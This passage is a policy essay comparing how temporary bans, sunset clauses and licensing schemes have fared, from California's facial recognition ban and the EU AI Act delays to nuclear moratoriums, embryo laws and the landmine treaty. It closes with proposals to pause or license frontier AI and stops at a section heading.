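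Postponing a law's start date can also undo it. While legislators keep moving the date back, nobody has to obey the law, and its opponents have more time to get it rewritten. The European Union has postponed large parts of its AI Act. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law, then replaced it before it took effect.

### California's three-year ban

Phil Ting's bill had no end date when he introduced it in February 2019. It barred police from using any biometric surveillance system with an officer's camera or its footage, and let people ask a court to stop violations, according to the text from the California Legislature. To show legislators how facial recognition software could fail, the ACLU used it to compare their photographs with a database of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 26 legislators, including Ting, Local News Matters (2019) reported.

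The Senate amended the bill twice. The first amendment would have ended the ban in January 2027, and the second brought the date forward to January 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center. The ACLU of Southern California attributed the three-year limit to Ting, while Bloomberg Law described it as a change the Senate approved. Both accounts fit Ting's explanation that colleagues would not accept a longer ban, since a sponsor short of votes may well offer the amendment. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Police body cams shouldn’t be surveillance tools* (2022) blamed the time limit on pressure from police agencies.

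The amended bill passed the Senate by 22 votes to 15. It needed 21, a majority of the chamber's 40 seats, so it would have failed with two fewer votes. The choice in 2019 may have been between a temporary ban and no ban.

EFF hoped the state would use the three years to evaluate the technology's effect on communities and then make the ban permanent. But the law did not require an evaluation.

In February 2022 Senator Steven Bradford introduced a bill to extend the ban indefinitely. Police agencies opposed it. On May 26 senators voted 19–9 for the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022), but it needed 21 votes to pass, so the 12 senators who did not vote had the same effect as opponents. The Senate agreed 38–0 to allow another vote, but the bill went to the inactive file the next day.

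With the same votes, a permanent ban would have survived. Its opponents would have needed 21 votes to repeal it, and only nine senators had voted against renewal. If all 12 non-voters had joined them, they would have had exactly 21, and they would still have needed the Assembly and the governor. Some of the 12 may have been away that day. Others may have wanted to avoid offending either the police or civil liberties groups, and because the ban had an expiry date, it lapsed without their having to vote against it.

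The ban and the right to sue over violations both ended in January 2023, and no conditions replaced them. Company policies still limited face recognition on California's body cameras. The manufacturer Axon had announced in 2019 that it would not add the feature for the foreseeable future, and the Los Angeles Times noted that software companies discouraged or barred such use on ethical grounds. But companies can change these policies, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watchlist.

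California legislators have tried at least twice to restore some limits. In 2023 Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed reinstating the body-camera ban for several years. In 2024 Ting proposed a condition instead, under which police could not rely on a match alone to justify an arrest or a search. Neither bill became law. Once the ban had lapsed, its supporters needed majorities in both chambers and the governor's consent to restore even part of it.

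### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling was also meant to be temporary, but has lasted four decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Under the text, the commission was to complete a comprehensive assessment by 1990 and then consider other limits. But the zero limit had no end date, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

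The commission's scientists later developed a method for calculating safe catches. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27.

Just over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the whaling moratorium, whereas Bradford needed a majority in each chamber to keep California's ban. If the moratorium had been due to expire in 1990, the three-quarters rule would have helped the whaling countries, because just over a quarter of the votes could have blocked a renewal. When nothing passes, the default stands, so the default matters more when it is harder to pass anything.

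A strong default can also drive out the governments that object to it. Norway formally objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales commercially. Iceland left the commission and later rejoined with a reservation that exempted it. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium has therefore lasted better as a formal rule than in practice, although whalers kill far fewer whales than before it began.

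### The case for expiry dates

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives supporters of a ban a reason to accept a sunset clause, at least for newly recognized risks. Temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that difference has large effects because passing any law takes so much effort. A legislature that acts early knows little about the risk, and an expiry date makes it return to the question when it knows more. It can also experiment more freely, because a mistaken law will lapse by itself.

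The argument is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the army regularly and vote in front of the public. In the first Congress, James Madison won an expiry date for a tax on imports. Some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Political scientists named this the veto player argument more than two centuries later.

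Facial recognition in 2019 was a good candidate for a temporary rule. The software was improving quickly, so the error rates that led legislators to ban it might have been out of date three years later. A planned review could also have reassured people who feared that a state ban would outlast the reasons for it.

California's experience gives more support to Kysar (2011), who argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. California's senators had an occasion to reconsider the ban in 2022, but they had no official study of its effects. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found that such laws work best when legislators believe the threat of expiry and must actively choose to renew. California met both conditions, which ensured that the Senate held a vote but gave senators no new information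 on which to base it.

Gersen mentions two other American laws with expiry dates. Congress renewed most of the temporary surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006, after intense debate, but let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse. Security agencies wanted the surveillance powers, while gun owners and manufacturers opposed the weapons ban. Two laws prove little, but they fit the theory of organized interests, under which a rule that gives many people a little protection is more likely to lapse at its expiry date than one that a powerful agency relies on.

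Hamilton's example also differs from California's because the government loses a power when army funding lapses, whereas the police were freed from a restriction when the body-camera ban lapsed. Legislators who want regular debate could put the expiry date on a permission instead, such as a three-year authorization to use facial recognition. They would get the same debate and the same chance to use new evidence, but the police would need enough votes for renewal to keep using the technology.

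### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its prohibitions on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2, 2025, and its duties for "high-risk" systems came later. These systems include software for hiring, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. The duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping technical records and providing for human oversight.

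In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The proposal led to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rule in the AI Act | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2, 2025 | No change |
| Duty to train staff about AI | February 2, 2025 | Same date, weaker duty |
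| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Two new prohibitions on sexual imagery | None | December 2, 2026 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, and keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

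The Commission had first proposed to link the start date to progress on this work. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final regulation made those deadlines the fixed start dates, so the duties will not start before December 2027 even if the standards are ready early.

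Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new units of the same model. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

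The omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

The EU kept all of its existing prohibitions and added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The new bans start on December 2, 2026, just over four months after the regulation's publication.

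### The rule on live facial recognition

One of the original prohibitions covers live facial recognition by police in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

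Even then, police can't use an exception until their country's legislature passes a law allowing it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and report each use to two regulators. Two trained people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

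The EU banned live use by default but let each country replace the ban with a licence, so the ban stays if a government does nothing. Delay in Brussels also helps keep the ban in place. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the rights assessment depended on a template the Commission had not published, which was a reason for police to wait. For hiring software, by contrast, missing guidance became a reason to let companies carry on without the new duties.

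Some countries have changed the default. Sweden's parliament allowed police to use live facial recognition from July 1, 2026, with a permit from a prosecutor or a court, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The permitted purposes closely follow the EU exceptions. Letting prosecutors issue permits may cause legal problems, because in a 2021 case from Estonia the EU's top court held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation was not independent enough to approve police access to phone records.

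taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live facial recognition in situations of particular danger at railway stations and other places they guard. The bill needed 316 votes, a majority of all members, but some members had already left the chamber. Parliament therefore had to confirm the majority after the summer, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that parliament did so on September 25 and that the upper house agreed the same day. The missing votes kept Germany's existing restriction in place for another two months, whereas missing votes helped to end California's ban.

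Hungary tested the prohibition much earlier. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was a minor offence, far below the AI Act's four-year threshold, so live facial recognition would have been very hard to reconcile with the Act. But police could try to avoid the prohibition by comparing still pictures after the event.

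The Act allows retrospective search of that kind but requires police to follow extra procedures. The digital rights network EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* gave their expected start date as around the middle of 2026. The procedures are among the high-risk duties, so the omnibus postponed them to December 2027. The ban on live use, which covers the same technology and the same police forces, started on time.

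### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it before its planned start in February 2026. The act covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year.

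Colorado legislators failed to agree on changes to the act in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to move the start date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Postponement was the only option acceptable both to those who wanted to keep the act and to those who wanted to gut it. It also gave opponents another legislative session, and by spring 2026 the federal government and xAI were challenging the act in court.

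On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure of AI use and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

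The new start date may also be postponed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new act requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which were optional under the old one. LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court stay was delaying them.

A repeal rate, measured as repeals per year in force, works badly for a case like Colorado's. The legislature repealed the act before it took effect, so the rate for that act alone is undefined. In a larger group, the act would add a repeal but no time in force. The EU's postponed duties would not count at all, because nobody repealed them.

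### Whether conditions are easier to postpone

The EU's explanation suggests that conditional rules are easier to postpone because they need more preparation. A company can't show that its hiring software meets a technical standard that hasn't been written. A ban needs less preparation, and the original prohibitions took effect on schedule even though the Commission didn't publish its guidelines on them until two days later. But bans also need enforcers, and several countries were late in naming the authorities that would impose fines for breaking the prohibitions. The fines themselves were not available until August 2025.

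Late preparation doesn't fully explain which start dates were postponed, though. Colorado's 2024 act did not depend on European-style technical standards, and its rulemaking was optional. Legislators postponed it because they disagreed about what it should require. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on schedule in August 2025, even though the code of practice meant to explain them had come out about two months late.

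The new EU ban on intimate images applies to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Developers have to work out which precautions qualify, much as they would under a high-risk duty, but the EU did not wait for a technical standard. Few politicians wanted to be seen delaying protection for the women and children in those images. Delaying the high-risk duties had no such obvious victims, and the duties would have cost many businesses money.

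Bans may also start on time because legislators choose to ban practices that few companies would defend. Few European companies depended on the practices that the AI Act prohibited in 2025, so few had much reason to ask for a delay. Companies might push as hard to postpone a ban on a profitable product as they would to postpone any licensing requirement.

What the law allows during the preparations probably matters more than how long they take. Under the high-risk rules, companies can sell hiring software without meeting the new duties until the standards and authorities are ready, so they lose nothing if the work is slow. Under the rule on live facial recognition, police have to wait until their country has passed a law. A licensing scheme could copy the facial recognition rule by forbidding the activity until the licensing body can issue licences. Companies would then want the standards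 finished quickly, but they would also fight the original law much harder, because a slow regulator could keep a harmless product off the market for years.

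## Longer records from other technologies

The oldest local ban on police facial recognition in the United States is seven years old, and many laws last that long because nobody acts to change them. Rules on gene splicing, embryo research, nuclear power, dangerous pathogens and landmines are older, and some have faced much stronger pressure than a rise in crime.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

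In 1976 Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Cambridge Day recounts that members of Harvard's biology faculty raised concerns and the city held public hearings. The press release announcing the hearings warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. After the second hearing, on July 7, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended it by three months.

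Meanwhile a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, studied the question and recommended allowing the research under special guidelines. The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed. He then voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

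The Cambridge City Council's 1977 ordinance required laboratories to train their staff and submit a manual of procedures to a city biohazards committee. In 1981 the council extended the rules to commercial manufacturing, with annual inspections of large plants and health checks for employees. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that Biogen, a young biotechnology company, had announced plans to move to the city, and that the committee's chairman said it was still interested as far as he knew. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for permits, 45 years after the first version, and makes permit holders pay for the committee's staff.

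Cambridge's council replaced its moratorium with a licence after about seven months. By then, its members had a study to inform their decision, which the California senators lacked when they voted on renewing the body-camera ban. Residents had written the study, which probably made the decision easier to accept for people who had wanted a ban, including the mayor.

Companies also had reasons to accept the permits. A firm deciding where to build a plant could learn in advance what the city would require, and could worry less about another sudden moratorium. Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the rules did not drive the industry out.

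But the permit system never faced a crisis. Public fear of gene splicing faded when the feared accidents did not happen, and the federal government began relaxing its own guidelines in 1978. Few people on either side oppose a licence that costs companies little and covers a technology the public no longer fears.

### Embryo research in Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain passed embryo laws within six weeks of each other in late 1990. Germany used the criminal law. The Federal Law Gazette's *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) forbids fertilizing an egg for any purpose except to start a pregnancy in the woman it came from, which rules out creating embryos for research. Britain set up a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Scientists can apply to it for a license to study embryos for listed purposes, but nobody may keep an embryo developing in a laboratory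 for more than 14 days.

Both laws have lasted 36 years. The German ban did not stop scientists from importing stem cells taken from embryos abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for public funding for a project that needed such cells. The request set off a strong national debate, according to *German Stem Cell Act*, a law journal article. Parliament responded in 2002 with a second law that allowed imports for important research, but only of cell lines created before that year. In April 2008 it moved the cut-off date to May 1, 2007.

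German scientists can therefore work with cells from embryos that researchers legally destroyed in other countries. San Francisco's police also relied on another jurisdiction when they asked Daly City to run their searches, but the German parliament openly debated the use of these cells and set a limit on it.

A second exception in 2011 allowed preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which tests embryos for serious disorders before doctors place them in the womb. Members voted 326 to 260 for it after an emotional debate, AP (2011) reported. The ordinance governing its use took effect in February 2014, more than two years after the amendment, according to DRZE's *Legal Regulation of PGD in Germany*.

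Britain's licence expanded further. Parliament added stem cell research to the permitted purposes in 2001, and in 2008 it allowed research on embryos that mix human and animal material. In 2015 it approved a fertility treatment that uses DNA from a third person. The next year the authority let a London laboratory edit the genes of human embryos under the existing law, with no new vote in Parliament. The 14-day limit did not change. In 2024 the authority recommended doubling it to 28 days, but Parliament is not known to have agreed.

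The British record supports the idea that licences survive while their conditions loosen, though the condition written as a number has not changed. The German record is harder to fit to the theory. By Schelling's argument for clear lines, a ban with one exception should gain others, and Germany did add two. But it has moved the cutoff date for imported cells only once in 24 years, and research on embryos themselves is still a crime.

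Part of the reason may be that the German ban has organized defenders. The churches have supported it, and many Germans connect the subject with the abuse of medicine under the Nazis.

Pressure on the German law is growing again. Biopolitical Times' *Germline Editing* (2024), which is critical of the campaign, describes scientists demanding access to embryos for research. In a profile from the German research ministry (BMBF's *Professor Dr Jochen Taupitz*), Taupitz, a specialist in medical law, objects that the legislation takes too little account of scientific progress. The Act's ban on egg donation may be the part most likely to change next, because infertile couples are more sympathetic campaigners than laboratories are. That ban is under review, according to Leopoldina's *Reproductive Medicine in Transition*.

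### State bans on new nuclear plants

Since the 1970s, 16 American states have restricted nuclear power plant construction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Few were complete bans. Several states forbade new plants until the federal government had a permanent site for nuclear waste, and others required a vote of the legislature or the public. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) lists the lack of a waste site as a primary reason for the restrictions, along with safety concerns, cost overruns and public opposition after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

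Six states have repealed their restrictions completely.

| State | Passed | Repealed | Approximate age at repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 33 years |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 years |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 43 years |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 years |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2026 | 39 years |
| New Jersey | 1970s | 2026 | 50 years |

Eight states still have nuclear moratoriums, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. They are Rhode Island (1974), California (1976), Hawaii (1978), Oregon (1980), Massachusetts (1982), Minnesota (1994), Maine and Vermont. Connecticut has lifted part of its ban, and New York's now covers only the Long Island area.

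No state fully repealed its nuclear restriction before 2016, although the laws had by then been in force for more than 300 years combined. From the start of 2016 to the start of December 2026, the laws were in force for about another 142 years combined, and states repealed six of them, a rate of 4.2% a year. The rate so far for local bans on facial recognition is 0.75%. A repeal rate estimated from the first three decades of the nuclear bans would have been far too low, and the facial recognition bans date back only seven years.

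For most of that time the nuclear bans had little effect, because few companies wanted to build reactors. Construction was expensive, and later reactors struggled to compete with cheap gas and wind power. The bans came under serious pressure only when governors and utilities wanted new plants.

The bans that ended did so because legislators who wanted reactors removed the condition. It was still unmet, since the country has no permanent waste site. A conditional moratorium can last for decades if its condition stays unmet, but legislators may stop caring about the condition. According to *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026), California's lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about their clean energy goals.

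Data centres explain the recent repeals better than the early ones. Four of the six repeals came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2021 the reasons were carbon targets and jobs in towns that were losing coal plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021). *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by 2026 governors of both parties were trying to keep up with rising demand for electricity, much of it from data centres. The political scientist Barry Rabe told Tomich that billions of dollars in federal support also helped explain the governors' interest. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists artificial intelligence first among the causes of the surge in demand, but it is the industry's main lobby and has an interest in emphasising a source of customers that attracts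 attention.

New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, argued for repeal as a way to lower household bills. "For costs to come down, we need more energy supply," she said in a statement carried by the American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). A high electricity bill, like an unsolved murder, is a visible harm that people can blame on a ban, whether or not the ban caused it. A reactor approved in 2026 would take many years to lower anyone's bill.

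Illinois first tried an exception to its ban on new nuclear reactors. Governor JB Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023, then agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). The state lifted the rest of the ban at the start of 2026, just as the exception was due to take effect. Germany's exceptions for stem cells and embryo testing held up much better. In Illinois, demand for electricity kept growing after the compromise, and small reactors could not meet it.

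Other states have put off the decision by commissioning studies. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would have allowed some newer reactor designs, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The legislature replaced that proposal with a study of partly lifting the ban, and the governor signed the bill on September 30. Minnesota ordered a study in May, according to MREA's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Nuclear Energy Study in Final Day of Session* (2026). Hawaii's study recommended that the state keep its moratorium, according to Kaufman's *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (2026).

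Massachusetts may be the next state to repeal its limits on new nuclear plants. A 1982 law there blocks any new plant unless voters approve it in a statewide ballot, and Governor Maura Healey proposed repealing the law in a bill on energy costs, according to New England Public Media's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026). Legislators have until January 5, 2027 to agree on the bill, and negotiations have dragged, Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill* reports. In New York, however, a senior Democratic state senator said he planned to propose a new two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

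### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other agent to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists who defend it say it helps them design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, while critics fear that an accident could start an outbreak. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

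That pause had no end date, but the government meant it to last only until it had a policy for reviewing such work. It lasted just over three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a framework that required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, so the licence was fairly narrow in practice.

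A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the White House described this as a pause "until a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" existed.

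Officials missed the 120-day deadline by almost 11 months. The new policy came out on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the pause in force until agencies have written their own guidance and set up the new reviews, which could take until mid-January 2027. Because research stayed suspended during the delay, the delay hurt the scientists rather than the people who wanted the work stopped. The reverse happened with the EU's high-risk rules.

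The 2026 policy combines a ban with a licence. The government will not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It may fund "potential" gain-of-function research, but only after an independent review body has checked that the project does not fall under the ban. The applicant must submit a plan for changing the experiments so that they stay outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

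The policy bans an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and its effect depends heavily on how officials apply it. The earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), and such a list can miss a new threat.

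Researchers first judge, in writing, whether the policy applies to their own projects. The review body may audit up to 25% of the cases in which they say it doesn't. That is a better check than any in San Francisco's or New Orleans's facial recognition rules. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) was unconvinced and asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

The ban also applies only to federal funding. A footnote says that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. A company that takes no federal funds is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and ignoring them may affect its eligibility for funding later.

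Congress did not vote to begin or end either pause, so presidents could stop the funding quickly in 2014 and 2025, and a later president can restart it just as quickly. The pressure also ran in a different direction than in New Orleans, because a crisis helps whichever side can blame the other's policy for it. Many people, including the president, suspected that research had caused the Covid pandemic, which strengthened the case for restriction.

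### The landmine treaty and the war in Ukraine

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the production, use, storage and transfer of landmines that a person sets off by stepping on or near them. It took effect in 1999 and had 166 member states by 2025. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Russia's western neighbours joined gradually, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and Poland in 2012, according to Delval and Rogers (2026) in *Legality and Reality*.

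Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made membership in the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, seem riskier to countries near Russia. On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their armed forces (JURIST, 2025, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*). Finland also moved to leave that summer.

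Withdrawal from the Ottawa landmine treaty takes effect six months after notice. The three Baltic states left on December 27, 2025, and Poland's exit was due on February 20, 2026, according to the mine clearance charity MAG. Finland left on January 10, 2026 (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026). Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that these withdrawals were the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

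The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged them to leave early. A country already at war can't withdraw, so a government that expects an invasion has to decide beforehand. Ukraine, which joined in 2005, tried to avoid this restriction in July 2025 by announcing that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other members rejected the move that December because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Their decision upheld the text but could hardly make Ukraine stop using mines. It also reminded the countries next to Russia that if they waited until they were at war, they could neither withdraw from the treaty nor suspend it.

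Because the ban was absolute, these governments could not apply to mine one stretch of border under supervision, so they withdrew and gave up every obligation in the treaty at once. Ukraine's attempted suspension suggests that at least one government wanted an option between full compliance and withdrawal. Still, a permit for threatened countries would have weakened the ban for everyone, since many governments can claim to be under threat. It would also have contradicted the treaty's supporters, who spent years persuading armies that no use of these weapons was acceptable.

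All five countries that withdrew from the ban had also joined an older protocol, amended in 1996, that restricts how armies may use mines but does not ban them. For example, armies must fence off or monitor some minefields. None of the five is known to have left the protocol. This weaker, conditional agreement outlasted the ban in these countries, perhaps because it allowed what their armies now wanted to do.

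Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that leaving put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Norway, which also borders Russia, seems to have agreed and stayed in the treaty. The threat from Russia was therefore not enough by itself to make a neighbour leave, though Norway was more attached to the ban than most countries because it had hosted the conference that adopted the text.

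Only 3% of the members have left, but the damage may spread through production and use of mines by other countries. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew a 2022 policy that had limited where American forces could use mines, Abramson reports. The United States was never bound by the treaty but had mostly acted in line with it for years, and a government can easily end such informal compliance with a memo.

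### Comparing the records

| Rule | Main pressure | Position by December 2026 | What affected its durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing moratorium, Cambridge, 1976 | Scientists wanted to begin the research | Permit system from 1977, still in the city's code in 2022 | A residents' panel designed the replacement |
| German embryo research ban, 1990 | Scientists and patients wanted access | In force with exceptions | Organized defenders; exceptions that stayed narrow |
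| British embryo licensing, 1990 | Scientists and patients wanted wider use | In force; more permitted purposes, same known time limit | A regulator that could approve new work; a limit set in days |
| State restrictions on nuclear plants, from 1974 | Climate goals, electricity demand and federal money | Six of 16 repealed, all since 2016 | Little reason to repeal until somebody wanted reactors |
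| US pathogen funding pauses, 2014 and 2025 | Scientists' objections; fear of laboratory accidents | First replaced by reviews; second followed by a partial ban | The executive branch could act alone |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Four confirmed exits and a fifth due in February 2026 | Members could leave only before a war |

The cases are poorly suited to a combined repeal rate because the rules differ in how they can be undone and in what they stop. A city council can reverse itself in an evening, whereas each member of a treaty decides separately whether to leave. A funding ban lets private laboratories continue their work, and a ban on nuclear construction leaves existing plants running.

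These five technologies are also well documented because people fought over them. When a company drops a risky product after a warning from its lawyers, or scientists abandon a field of research because they find it distasteful, there is no vote or repeal to study. If such decisions are common, restraint is more durable than the famous cases suggest. Under some licensing schemes, officials have probably also approved every application without anyone writing about it.

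The conclusion also depends on the date of the comparison. At the end of 2015, no state had completely repealed a nuclear ban and no country had withdrawn from the landmine treaty, so both cases would have looked like evidence that bans are almost permanent.

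## What the pause and licensing proposals for frontier AI would require

Most proposals for frontier AI concern models that nobody has built yet, whereas reactors, landmines and embryo research already existed when governments restricted them. Drafters therefore have to define a future product by something officials can check, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a test. By early December 2026, no government had imposed a pause and Congress had not passed a licensing law, though the Trump administration was informally deciding when some models could go on general release.

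### From six months to no set date

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. That October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not limit what they could build. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

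The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition had no time limit and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. That makes it a moratorium, despite the word "prohibition". The one-sentence demand names nobody to judge whether the two conditions have been met, and includes no penalty or means of detecting violations.

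A rule that banned only superintelligence would also let companies keep building more capable models until one was superintelligent, and a company might not realize it had broken the rule until afterwards.

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow a superintelligent system, even if there were convincing evidence that it was safe. A week before the bill's release on September 23, 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposal, Kennedy's kill switch bill or Josh Hawley's safety bill.

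### An off switch and a halt

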